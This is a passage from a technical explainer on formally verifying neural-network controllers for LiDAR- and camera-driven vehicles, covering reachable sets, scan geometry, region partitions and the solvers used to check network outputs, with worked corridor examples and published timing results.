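# Formally verifying neural network controllers for LiDAR-driven vehicles: which starting states can be proved safe

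## What does it mean to certify a set of starting states for a LiDAR-driven vehicle?

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser beams in many directions and uses the returning light to measure the distance to the nearest surface along each beam. Mobile robots, drones and some self-driving cars carry such scanners. In some of these vehicles, a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters that engineers fit to data, turns the measured distances directly into steering or motor commands. Engineers usually judge such a controller by letting it drive and counting the collisions. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the vehicle will not hit an obstacle from any starting position, heading and speed in a given set. Researchers have attempted such proofs for a simulated robot in a mapped room and for a LiDAR-driven racing car. Every such proof applies to a mathematical model of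 the vehicle, its scanner and its surroundings.

### Once round the loop

Our example is a small robot in a room for which we have an exact map. The robot's *state* $x(t)$ is the list of numbers that describe it at time step $t$: two coordinates for its position, and perhaps its heading and speed. The *obstacles* are the walls and any other parts of the floor plan that the robot must not touch.

At each time step, or tick, the scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along every one of its rays. The resulting list of distances is the *LiDAR scan*. With a fixed map and a perfect sensor, the state alone determines the scan, so we can write the scan as a function $d(x(t))$, the *observation model*. The neural network takes in the scan and puts out a command $u(t)$. The command then moves the robot to its next state, according to the vehicle's equations of motion $f$:

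$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad u(t) = \mathrm{NN}(d(x(t))).$$

The new state produces a new scan, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. The sequence of states $x(0), x(1), x(2), \dots$ is a *trajectory*. This model has no randomness, so each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, study a loop of this kind, with rays spread evenly around a full circle and a network of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. They call a trajectory safe if the robot's position is outside every obstacle at every time step. The *safe initial-state set* is a set of starting states from which every trajectory is safe.

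A room is too complex to work through by hand, so this example uses a corridor with a wall at the end and a single ray pointing forward. The numbers are invented. The state is the distance $d$ to the wall in metres, and the scan is the same number. The network is one neuron, $u = \max(0,\ 0.5d - 1)$, which gives the distance to drive in the next tick. The robot drives 4 m when it is 10 m from the wall and 2 m when it is 6 m away. At 2 m or closer, it does not move.

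### Checking a given starting set

Suppose the robot may start anywhere from 6 to 10 m from the wall. This interval contains infinitely many states, but we can run all of it through the loop at once. The possible distances range from 4 to 6 m after one tick, from 3 to 4 m after two, and from 2.5 to 3 m after three. The intervals shrink toward 2 m and never reach the wall.

Each of these intervals is a *reachable set*, meaning all the states the system can be in at a given time when it starts in a given set. The term can also mean all the states the system can be in up to that time. Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* uses "reach set" for the first meaning and "reach tube" for the second. If the reachable set up to some time contains no collision, the vehicle is safe until then.

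Computing exact reachable sets takes a lot of time when there are many rays and hundreds of neurons. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that the running time of exact methods grows exponentially. Most tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If this set stays clear of the obstacles, the exact set does too, so the extra states cannot invalidate a safety proof. A set that left out some reachable states could miss a collision. A method is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system as safe, assuming its model of the system is accurate.

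Overestimating the states a robot can reach can cause false alarms. Suppose a crude tool tracks one range for the distance and another for the command, but not the connection between them. The starting distances run from 6 to 10 m and the commands from 2 to 4 m. The tool has to allow for the nearest robot making the longest move, so its next range of distances runs from 2 to 8 m. One tick later, the commands run from 0 to 3 m and the distances from −1 to 8 m. That range includes distances that would mean a collision, so the proof fails, although the exact calculation shows that no robot gets within 2 m of the wall.

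*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem in two dimensions. A robot passes safely above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. But a tool that encloses all the robot's possible positions in one convex shape (a shape without dents) must include the space between the two routes, where the obstacle is.

So a failed proof does not show that the vehicle is dangerous. Showing that requires a *counterexample*, a starting state from which the vehicle collides when the original model is run without approximation. If the analyst runs the model from a suspicious state and the vehicle does not collide, the question stays open, and the next step is to tighten the sets and try again.

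### Finding the safe states

Often there is no particular starting set to check, and the question is where the robot can safely start at all. The natural way to answer it is to work backward from the states already in collision, adding every state that leads into them in one tick, then every state that leads into those, until no new states turn up. The remaining states are safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey, recommends computing sets forward for a specific worst-case starting set, and backward to find out in general where safety holds. Mitchell proves that if the sets are exact, both directions give the same verdict on a given starting set over a given time.

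Some starting states are unsafe if the robot's motor carries out every command one tick late. The state now needs two numbers, the distance to the wall and the command still pending. If the robot starts at rest 8 m from the wall with no command pending, its distances at successive ticks are 8, 8, 5, 2 and 0.5 m, where it stops. If it starts the same way from 10 m, they are 10, 10, 6, 2 and 0 m, so it hits the wall.

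Working backward, a state collides in the next tick if the pending command is at least as long as the remaining distance, and from there one can trace the danger back to the robots at rest. The safe ones are exactly those that start less than 10 m from the wall. (Starting further away is worse, because the network then orders longer moves.)

Suppose the analysis is inexact. If it marks every start from 9 m outward as unsafe, the certificate for starts below 9 m is still true, though it leaves out the safe starts between 9 and 10 m. If it marks only the starts from 11 m outward, the certificate covers a robot at 10.5 m that will crash. The analysis must therefore make the unsafe set too large rather than too small. The remaining states form an *under-approximation* of the safe set, which lies wholly inside the true one and may be smaller, so a starting state outside it may still be safe. Rober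 and colleagues object to an earlier method that under-approximated the backward sets because it can miss states that lead to the target and so cannot guarantee safety. Sun and colleagues instead under-approximate the safe set, and they note that their result may not be the largest possible.

Going backward has its own difficulties. Rober and colleagues stress that a ReLU network is generally not invertible. In the corridor, the network outputs a command of zero for every distance up to 2 m, so the command alone doesn't determine the distance. Mitchell adds that trajectories that converge going forward diverge going backward, which makes small numerical errors grow. With the prompt motor, our interval of distances halves at each tick going forward, so it doubles at each tick going backward.

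### The network alone

It is easier to leave out the vehicle and prove only that the network's outputs are acceptable for some set of inputs, for instance that the command is zero whenever the wall is within 2 m. Tran and Xiang distinguish this network-level verification from verification of the whole control system, where the property usually concerns the vehicle's states.

With either motor, our one-neuron network has the property just mentioned. The robot never hits the wall with the prompt motor, but with the slow one it crashes when starting from 10 m. The network still commands zero at 2 m, as the property requires, but this is one tick too late. The property covers a single pass through the network, whereas a collision depends on how the vehicle responds to a whole series of commands.

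The best-known case of this gap comes from aviation. ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, and an early prototype compressed its large rule table into 45 small ReLU networks. Researchers verified many properties of the individual networks, such as always advising a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which make collisions easier to avoid. Their search still found near-collisions, usually in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back.

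### Test drives

A single simulated crash is enough to show that a set of starting states is unsafe, but no number of runs without a crash can prove that a continuous set is safe, because it contains infinitely many starting states and each run covers only one.

Random simulation can miss unsafe starting states even after more than a million runs. Bak and Tran simulated their aircraft in batches of 1.5 million random encounters, with a hundred batches for each of two situations. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch found 17.07 unsafe encounters on average. When the gap in altitude was closing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found none, and someone who ran only one would very probably have seen no sign that the system was unsafe. In the few failures these batches found, the avoiding aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less, but the backward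 analysis found a failure at 964.1 feet per second.

Random runs give a useful estimate of how often failures happen under a chosen distribution of starting states, but they don't prove that every state in a set is safe. *Falsification*, which deliberately searches for a failure, may find failures that random sampling misses. Manganaris and colleagues say it needs fewer assumptions than proof and scales better. But if the search finds no failure, one may still exist.

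A dense enough grid of runs can cover the starting states between grid points, but the proof then depends on a proven bound on how far neighbouring runs can drift apart. Tran and Xiang describe neural network methods that rely on such a bound. It is not easy to get for a LiDAR-driven vehicle, because if the robot moves a centimetre, a ray that was hitting the edge of a table may hit the far wall instead, and the measured distance jumps.

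### What the certificate has to state

A *certificate* is the statement that a successful verification run yields, and it must be more specific than "This robot is safe." Mitchell defines a safety problem by a system model, a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states. For a LiDAR-driven vehicle with a neural network controller, it helps to be more explicit, and a complete certificate needs six entries.

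- The starting set, in every state variable and not only position. Bak and Tran proved a version of the aircraft system safe for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The failure at 964.1 lies just outside that range.
- The horizon, meaning the number of time steps the proof covers. From 10 m, the corridor robot with the slow motor is free of collisions for three ticks and hits the wall on the fourth. Reachability methods generally give guarantees over a finite time, while the definition of safety in Sun and colleagues covers all future steps.
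- The property. Sun and colleagues require that the robot's position, a point, lies outside the obstacles at whole time steps. A real robot has a width and can clip a corner between two ticks, so a proof about its body in continuous motion has to allow for both.
- The vehicle model $f$, with its delays and limits. One tick of delay was enough to ruin the corridor robot.
- The exact network, including anything that processes its inputs. Bak and Tran obtained their proof for a version that rounds the state before it enters the network, and they warn that the safety of the rounded version does not carry over to the original. Retraining changes the weights and calls for a new proof.
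- The scanner model $d(x)$: the map, the number and directions of the rays, and the measurement errors, if the model allows for any. If somebody moves a chair after the proof, the scans change, and the certificate is about a room that no longer exists.

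## How can a LiDAR scan be written as a function of the vehicle's position?

In the corridor example, the scan was a single number equal to the state. In a room, a robot receives dozens or hundreds of distances, and each depends on where the robot is, which way it faces and which piece of wall the ray hits. A proof has to apply this relation to whole sets of states, so we need the observation model $d(x)$ as an explicit formula. If the walls are flat and the robot never turns, basic geometry gives an exact formula.

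### One ray and one wall

Let $p$ be the robot's position on the floor plan. The ray leaves at a fixed angle $a$, in the direction $e = (\cos a, \sin a)$. This vector has length 1, so after a distance $r$ the ray has reached the point $p + re$. The wall is the line of all points $z$ with $n \cdot z = c$, where $n$ is a vector of length 1 that points towards the wall at right angles to it, and $c$ is a constant. The ray meets the wall when

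$$n \cdot (p + re) = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{c - n \cdot p}{n \cdot e}.$$

The numerator is the robot's perpendicular distance to the wall. The denominator is the cosine of the angle between the ray and $n$, which is constant while the robot keeps its heading. The reading $r$ is therefore an *affine* function of the position, meaning a sum of constant multiples of the coordinates, plus a constant.

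The network in the study by Sun and colleagues does not take in $r$ itself. They first turn each distance into the vector $re$, which points from the robot to the spot that the ray hits, so a scanner with $N$ lasers supplies $2N$ numbers. This vector is affine in the position too:

$$re = -\frac{e\,n^{\top}}{n \cdot e}\,p + \frac{c}{n \cdot e}\,e.$$

For the wall $x = 10$ and a ray at 45 degrees, $n = (1, 0)$, $c = 10$ and $n \cdot e = \cos 45° \approx 0.707$, so $r = \sqrt{2}\,(10 - p_x)$ and $re = (10 - p_x,\ 10 - p_x)$. From the position (4, 3), the ray travels 8.49 m and hits the wall at (10, 9). The reading drops by 1.41 m if the robot moves 1 m closer to the wall, and stays the same if it moves parallel to the wall.

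That last statement holds only while the ray keeps hitting this wall. Suppose the room stretches from (0, 0) to (10, 12), and a cabinet against the bottom wall fills the space from $x = 6$ to $x = 8$ and from $y = 0$ to $y = 5$. From (4, 2.9), the ray hits the front of the cabinet after 2.83 m. From (4, 3.1), only 20 cm away, it just clears the cabinet's corner at (6, 5) and reaches the wall $x = 10$, so the reading triples to 8.49 m.

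The formula changes where the 45-degree ray meets a corner, and following the ray backward from each corner gives these positions. The ray grazes the corner at (6, 5) from every position on the line running down from it to (1, 0). The corner of the room at (10, 12) gives a second line, which runs back to (0, 2). Below this second line the ray hits the wall $x = 10$, and above it the ray hits the top wall, where the formula is $r = \sqrt{2}\,(12 - p_y)$. The two formulas agree on the second line, so the reading does not jump there, but above the line it depends on $p_y$ instead of $p_x$. The two lines divide the free floor into three regions with one affine formula each.

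### Cutting up the floor plan

With many lasers, we need regions in which each ray hits the same wall from every position. Sun and colleagues call a region *imaging-adapted* if, for each laser, the points its ray hits from all positions in the region form a single line segment. They prove that the whole scan is an affine function of position in such a region. Their algorithm for finding these regions generalises what we just did with the cabinet.

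The method starts from the vertices, which are all the corners of the room and of the obstacles. From each vertex, it draws one line per laser, in the direction opposite to the laser's. Each line stops at the first obstacle, because a robot beyond that obstacle could not see the vertex. These lines and the obstacle edges together form a set of straight segments.

Next, the algorithm finds all the points where segments cross. It uses a *plane sweep*, a standard method in computational geometry that moves a horizontal line down the floor plan. As the line moves, the algorithm keeps a list of the segments the line currently meets, ordered from left to right. Two segments can cross only if they first become neighbours in this list, so the algorithm tests only neighbours.

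The crossing points and the pieces of segment between them form a graph on the floor. In the last step, the program follows this graph, always taking the rightmost turn, until it returns to where it started. Each loop encloses one cell, and the program stores the cell's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, because the solver that later analyses the network works with convex sets. In our single-ray example, the region that wraps around the cabinet was not convex, but eight evenly spaced lasers avoid this problem because a cut splits every right-angled obstacle corner.

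These cuts are enough because the edge a ray hits cannot change while the robot stays inside one cell. To switch to another edge, the ray must pass through a vertex, either the end of the current edge or the corner of an obstacle that comes into the way. At that moment the robot is on the backward line from that vertex, which is one of the cuts, and no cut runs through the inside of a cell.

Sun and colleagues state the running time as $O(M \log M + I \log M)$, where $M$ is the number of segments and $I$ the number of crossings, so for large inputs the time is at most some constant times the expression in brackets. They also measured the running time on a laptop-class processor. In tests with 8 vertices, as many as a rectangular room with one rectangular obstacle has, the program found 111 regions for 8 lasers and 17,237 for 118. Their largest tests had 12 vertices. We calculated the third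 column below ourselves.

| Lasers (12 vertices) | Regions | Regions ÷ lasers² | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 2.14 | 0.03 |
| 38 | 2,418 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| 120 | 23,347 | 1.62 | 8.1 |
| 218 | 76,337 | 1.61 | 37.1 |
| 298 | 142,487 | 1.60 | 86.6 |

Sun and colleagues write in the accompanying text that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of lasers and vertices, and they kept that sentence in the 2019 conference version. Their measurements contradict it. The third column settles at 1.6, which indicates quadratic growth, where doubling the number of lasers quadruples the number of regions. If the growth from 8 to 38 lasers had been exponential and had continued at the same rate, 298 lasers would have produced more than a hundred trillion regions.

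The construction explains why the number of regions grows quadratically. With $V$ vertices and $N$ lasers there are at most $VN$ cuts. Two straight segments that are not parallel cross at most once, so the cuts have fewer than $(VN)^2/2$ crossings, and the number of regions grows roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. For a fixed room, the number of regions therefore grows at most about as fast as $N^2$. With 12 vertices and 298 lasers the limit is about 6.4 million crossings. The actual number of regions is far lower, because cuts from the same laser are parallel and most cuts soon run into an obstacle. The text makes the same mistake when it calls the running time of the naive method, which tests all pairs of segments for crossings, exponential, since $M$ segments have only $M(M-1)/2$ pairs.

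Between 120 and 298 lasers, the running time grows by a factor of 10.7 and the number of regions by a factor of 6.1. The difference may arise because the proof of the theorem takes its bound from the plane sweep alone, while the program also shoots the rays and traces the cells.

Computing the partition takes little work compared with using it for verification. With 142,487 regions and 298 lasers, the observation model consists of about 42 million small affine formulas. To follow the robot from region to region, a verifier may have to consider about 20 billion ordered pairs of regions. Sun and colleagues therefore build a second, coarser partition from a few "primary" lasers so that they can rule out many pairs at once.

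### When the vehicle turns

All of this assumes a fixed heading. Sun and colleagues state this assumption and give the example of a quadrotor that flies in any direction without rotating. But a car has to rotate to change direction. If the vehicle's heading is $\theta$ and the ray leaves at an angle $\alpha$ to that heading, the direction $e$ in our formula depends on $\theta + \alpha$, so the denominator is no longer constant.

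With the robot 6 m from the wall $x = 10$ and the ray mounted at 45 degrees, the readings at headings of −10, 0 and 10 degrees are 7.32, 8.49 and 10.46 m. If the reading were an affine function of heading, the middle value would be halfway between the outer two, at 8.89 m. The cuts also rotate with the heading, so a region that is imaging-adapted at one heading has a cut running through it at another. Dividing the headings into narrow slices reduces the error in each slice but doesn't remove it, so the proof has to account for it.

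Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, faced this problem with a small racing car that drives through a loop of corridors with right-angled right turns. Its scanner covers 270 degrees with 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, and they cap the readings at 5 m because they found their unit unreliable beyond that. They write the model out by hand for the few walls that the rays can reach. The worst case is a car in the middle of a turn, where there are four: the right and left walls of the old corridor, and the near and far walls of the new one. Let $\varphi_i = \theta + \alpha_i$ be the angle of ray $i$, measured from the direction of the old corridor and positive to the left. Let $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_l$ be the directions in which the car sees the inner and the outer corner of the turn. With the walls' names spelled out, the reading is

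$$r_i = \begin{cases} d_{\text{right}} / \cos(90° + \varphi_i) & \text{if } \varphi_i \le \gamma_r,\\ d_{\text{near}} / \cos(180° + \varphi_i) & \text{if } \gamma_r < \varphi_i \le -90°,\\ d_{\text{far}} / \cos(\varphi_i) & \text{if } -90° < \varphi_i \le \gamma_l,\\ d_{\text{left}} / \cos(90° - \varphi_i) & \text{if } \gamma_l < \varphi_i. \end{cases}$$

Each line is the formula for one ray and one wall. It divides the perpendicular distance to the wall by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the wall's normal (the direction perpendicular to the wall). The conditions on the right determine which wall the ray hits. The model also assumes that every beam returns from the surface it hits, which shiny surfaces in a real corridor can prevent.

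Dividing by a cosine makes the reading far more sensitive to heading when a ray is nearly parallel to a wall than when it hits the wall head-on. At half a metre from the wall, turning the ray from 0 to 1 degree off the normal changes the reading by less than a tenth of a millimetre. Turning it from 80 to 81 degrees changes the reading by 32 cm, from $0.5/\cos 80° = 2.88$ m to 3.20 m. Just past 84 degrees, the reading reaches the 5 m cap. Such angles are common in a corridor, because every ray that points ahead along it is nearly parallel to the side walls.

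This is harmless in a single simulated run, because the computer knows the heading and evaluates the formula. A verifier must handle a range of headings. If that range spans one degree, the verifier must allow for every reading between 2.88 and 3.20 m on this ray, and for similar ranges on the neighbouring rays. The network turns these ranges into a range of steering commands, which widens the range of headings at the next tick. Ivanov and colleagues say these near-parallel rays are why it is hard to keep the approximation error small.

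The conditions in the formula cause a different difficulty. Each ray hits exactly one wall when the position and heading are known, but when they are known only to within a range, the corner may lie inside the ray's range of possible directions, and the ray may hit either wall. No single line of the formula covers both cases, so the verifier has to split the analysis into two separate paths. More rays near corners mean more splits, and Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the effort grows exponentially with the number of rays.

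This is right as a worst case for a tool that treats the wall each ray hits as independent of the others. Suppose the position is known and the heading is uncertain by 2 degrees. With rays a quarter of a degree apart, about eight of them could fall on either side of a given corner, which makes 256 combinations if the rays are independent. Only nine of these are geometrically possible, because the rays pass the corner in order, so if one ray has moved to the next wall, every ray ahead of it has too. A tool that used this ordering would have far fewer paths to follow at each corner, although the paths would still multiply from one tick to the next.

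### When there are no walls to write down

The LiDAR formulas work because the surroundings are a few straight walls with known positions and the scanner measures only distance. A camera image has no such simple relation to the vehicle's state. Researchers who verify camera-driven controllers have dealt with this in several ways, with different guarantees.

If the scene is simple enough, a camera's optics can still be written as equations. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera, where the camera sees only the two edge lines of a runway, in black and white. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point's position in the image is its sideways or vertical offset divided by its depth, so the equations again involve division. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise affine functions, so it cannot represent this quotient exactly.

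They solve this by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway line appear in the image, instead of by its position and pitch. This takes four numbers, plus a fifth computed from them. A pixel should light up if the runway line crosses one of its four edges. To test one edge, the program checks that the ends of the runway line lie on opposite sides of the pixel edge, and that the ends of the pixel edge lie on opposite sides of the runway line. In the new coordinates, each check compares the signs of two affine expressions. Absolute values are enough to compare signs, because $a$ and $b$ have the same sign exactly when $|a + b| = |a| + |b|$. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$.

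The camera thus becomes a neural network whose weights are calculated from the camera's dimensions rather than learned. Joining it to the controller gives a single network that maps state to command, which existing network verifiers can analyse. The division by depth has moved into the aircraft's equations of motion, which now have to describe how the runway's image changes from one time step to the next.

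The construction needs $68 \times q \times q$ neurons per runway line for an image of $q$ by $q$ pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested it with 16 by 16 pixels, which takes 17,408 neurons per line. A megapixel image would take about 68 million. Checking the network took 76 seconds on average for each region of the state space, so a full pass over their grid of 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours at that rate. The guarantee holds for an ideal camera, a runway of known dimensions and an image without noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the missing noise as a limitation, along with the restriction to affine pieces and the growth of the network with the number of pixels.

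A safety proof doesn't need an exact formula, because bounds that contain every possible image would be enough. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) compute such bounds by treating the image as a stack of cut-outs that move separately. One of their test systems is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. When the first joint turns, the cut-out of the first link rotates by the same angle. The cut-out of the second link rotates by its own angle and shifts to the end of the first link.

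For a range of joint angles, say 45 to 50 degrees, the tool DeepG bounds the value of every pixel in each cut-out from below and above with two affine functions of the movement. Estornell and colleagues then stack the cut-outs back into a full image and carry the bounds through this step, the controller and the equations of motion. This gives a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the image took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step, depending on the system. The sets loosen over longer horizons. They also tended to be looser for larger images, possibly in part because each image size had its own controller.

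This guarantee depends on the scene being such a stack of movable pieces, with a known rule that ties each piece to the state. A simulator that draws its pictures this way meets that condition, but a real street with shadows, rain and passing pedestrians can't be separated into a few such pieces. Estornell and colleagues say that a real-world system would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

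One can also train a network to produce the observation instead of computing it from geometry. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) record camera images at many sampled states and fit a network that maps a state to an image. Earlier work used image generators that also took random numbers as input, to make the images more varied. A verifier then has to allow for every value of these numbers, and so for many images that the camera would never produce. Geng and colleagues leave out the random numbers, so their network produces exactly one image per state.

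They train the image generator to be most accurate in the parts of each image that most affect the controller's command. To find these parts, they cover small patches of the image in turn and record how much the command changes, then give errors in the most influential patches the most weight. They also penalize the generator when the controller responds differently to the generated image and the real one. On a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, this narrowed the range within which the verifier could place the system's safety margin by a factor of 1.9 to 69, compared with an image generator that uses random numbers.

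The sets that Geng and colleagues compute are sound for the closed loop in which the trained network replaces the camera. The proof applies to the vehicle with its real camera only if we also know how much the commands resulting from the network and the camera can differ at every state the vehicle might reach. Training reduces the average difference over sampled states. That average can be very low even if the network is badly wrong about a few rare states, and the vehicle may drive through one of them.

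## How can every output of the neural network be covered?

Within an imaging-adapted region, the scan is an affine function of the robot's position. The next step in the proof is to find every command the network can output for scans taken in that region. One can split the network's behaviour into finitely many affine cases and check each exactly, or bound all its outputs above and below by simpler functions.

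### One affine function per phase pattern

A ReLU neuron has two *phases*, active when it passes on its weighted sum and inactive when it outputs zero. In either phase its output is an affine function of its input, so fixing the phase of every neuron makes the whole network affine. With $M$ neurons there are $2^M$ phase patterns, so up to $2^M$ cases to check.

To see how many of these cases can really occur, take the corridor robot again, with one ray that measures a distance $r$ between 8 and 10 m. Its network now has two neurons:

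$$h_1 = \max(0,\ r-7), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 9-r), \qquad u = h_1 + h_2.$$

As before, $u$ is the distance to drive in the next tick. (This would be a terrible controller close to the wall, because below 7 m the robot drives further the nearer it gets. We only use it between 8 and 10 m.)

Neuron 1 is active at every distance from 7 m upward, so two of the four patterns, those in which it is inactive, can't occur here. From 8 to 9 m both neurons are active, and $u = (r-7) + (9-r) = 2$. Above 9 m only neuron 1 is active, and $u = r - 7$ rises from 2 to 3 m. The commands therefore range from exactly 2 to 3 m.

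Larger networks have few possible patterns for a similar reason. Inside one region of a room, the weighted sum of each neuron in the first layer is an affine function of the robot's position, so the neuron switches along a straight line on the floor. If the layer has $m$ neurons, their lines cut the region into at most $1 + m + m(m-1)/2$ pieces, with one pattern in each. For 30 neurons that is at most 466 patterns, compared with $2^{30}$, or about a billion, if the neurons could switch independently. This limit doesn't depend on the number of rays, because all the readings depend on the same two coordinates.

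### Two solvers and one list of constraints

Sun and colleagues search through the patterns with a method called *satisfiability modulo convex programming* (SMC). They ask whether the robot can get from a region $R$ to a region $R'$ in one tick, and write the question as a list of constraints. Here $p$ is the position part of the state $x$, and a prime marks the values one tick later:

$$p \in R, \qquad p' \in R', \qquad x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad d = P_R\,p + Q_R,$$

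$$t^1 = W^0 d + w^0, \qquad t^l = W^{l-1}h^{l-1} + w^{l-1}, \qquad u = W^L h^L + w^L.$$

The first line contains the two regions, the equations of motion, which have to be linear, and the affine formula for the scan in $R$. If the state includes other variables such as speed, they get ranges too. The second line is the network with $L$ hidden layers, where $t^l$ holds the weighted sums of layer $l$ and $h^l$ its outputs. Each neuron also has a true-or-false variable $b$ for its phase:

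$$b \Rightarrow (h = t \text{ and } t \ge 0), \qquad \text{not } b \Rightarrow (h = 0 \text{ and } t < 0).$$

A Boolean satisfiability solver picks a phase for every neuron without using the weights, the room or the motion. With the phases fixed, all the remaining constraints are linear, and a convex solver can quickly determine whether any position, scan and command satisfy them. If so, the robot can make the move. Otherwise the convex solver returns an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but could be if any one were dropped. The Boolean solver then excludes every pattern that contains the combination of phases in that set, and picks another.

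Suppose we want to know whether the corridor robot, starting 8 to 10 m from the wall, can get within 5 m of it in one tick, with $r' = r - u$. The Boolean solver might begin with both neurons inactive. This is impossible because neuron 1 is inactive only when $r - 7 < 0$, which contradicts $r \ge 8$. The contradiction doesn't involve neuron 2, so the solver can exclude both patterns in which neuron 1 is inactive. With both neurons active, the robot drives 2 m and stays at least 6 m away, which contradicts $r' \le 5$. With only neuron 1 active, it ends up exactly 7 m away, which also contradicts $r' \le 5$. The move is therefore impossible, and three convex problems were enough to rule out all four patterns.

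An irreducible set is not always the most useful one. With both neurons inactive, the robot doesn't move and stays at least 8 m away, which also contradicts $r' \le 5$. This contradiction involves both phases, so it would have excluded only one pattern.

The usual alternative is *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP), which writes each neuron as a set of inequalities with a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1:

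$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge t, \qquad h \le Mb, \qquad h \le t + M(1-b).$$

In this formula, $M$ is a constant larger than any possible value of $|t|$. With $b = 1$ the inequalities force $h = t$, and with $b = 0$ they force $h = 0$. A solver first lets $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, then splits the problem into the cases $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ where necessary. A very large $M$ causes numerical errors. If $M$ is a million and the solver treats $b = 0.000001$ as zero, an inactive neuron can output 1 instead of 0.

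Sun and colleagues give this instability as a reason for using SMC, and cite earlier work in which SMC performed better with many Boolean variables. Their own timing tests do not include a MILP solver. SMC solvers also round numbers, and Sun and colleagues note in the 2019 version that they did not analyse the resulting errors. Results from a related tool suggest that neither approach is always faster. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe a verifier with its own search over phases in *Marabou 2.0*. They added a mode that passes the problem to a commercial MILP solver, because the search and the solver can do well on different problems.

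### Sorting the patterns of a region in advance

The contradiction between $r \ge 8$ and $r - 7 < 0$ has nothing to do with where the robot is going, so there is no need to find it again for every target region. Sun and colleagues therefore pre-process each region. They leave out the target and the motion, run the solver on what remains until it has dealt with every pattern, and store the contradictions. All later checks that start from this region reuse them. (The 2018 formula for adding the stored contradictions lacks a negation sign, which the 2019 version supplies.)

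The selected results below show how long this took for one region and various networks on a laptop-class processor. Sun and colleagues call the contradictions "counterexamples", but these are unrelated to crashes.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Patterns that occur | Contradictions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 |
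| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 44,773 | 12,533 |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 319 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 |

Sun and colleagues compare the 11 patterns of the smallest network with $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion. But they list a network with two layers of 40 neurons as having 82, so their counts seem to include two output neurons, which have no phases. The right comparison is probably $2^{30}$, or 1.1 billion, and 11 is still a huge reduction from that.

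Adding layers increases computation time far more than adding neurons to a layer. A network with 62 neurons in three layers took three and a half hours, while one with 702 neurons in a single hidden layer took about two and a half. Doubling the width also had a larger effect in deeper networks. It multiplied the time by about 10 with one layer (from 300 to 600 neurons), by 61 with two layers (from 40 to 80 neurons per layer), and by about 2,200 with three layers (from 10 to 20 per layer).

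The two networks with 102 neurons have similar numbers of patterns, 68 and 58, but the deeper one needed 15 times as many contradictions, so extra patterns don't explain the extra time. According to Sun and colleagues, the reason is that contradictions about early layers are more powerful. In the first layer, a single phase can contradict the region, as with neuron 1 in the corridor, and excluding it removes half of all patterns. A neuron in the second layer receives different inputs depending on which first-layer neurons are active, so a contradiction about it may also have to include many of their phases. A contradiction that involves 10 phases removes only one pattern in 1,024, so the solver needs many more of them.

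The contradictions stored during pre-processing make the later checks much faster. Sun and colleagues timed the transition check for 17 networks, with a one-hour limit. All 17 checks finished in 0.1 to 194 seconds with the stored contradictions, but 14 ran out of time without them. For the other three networks, the stored contradictions made the check 100 to 1,000 times faster.

These times exclude the pre-processing. For the network with 32 neurons in three layers, pre-processing would save time even for a single check, since it took 5.7 seconds and cut the check from 389 seconds to 0.4. For the network with 182 neurons in two layers, pre-processing took three and a half hours, much longer than the time limit that stopped the plain check. Whether it saves time there depends on how many later checks reuse the result.

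The pre-processing also has to cover every region of the room. Sun and colleagues tried eight regions for a network with two layers of 40 neurons. Each region contained between 3 and 55 patterns and took 54 to 216 seconds, with an average of 124. At that average, the 137 regions of their 12-vertex room with 8 lasers would take almost five hours, and the 23,347 regions with 120 lasers would take about 34 days. The actual times might be lower, because smaller regions tend to contain fewer patterns and several processors could share the regions.

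### NP-hard in general

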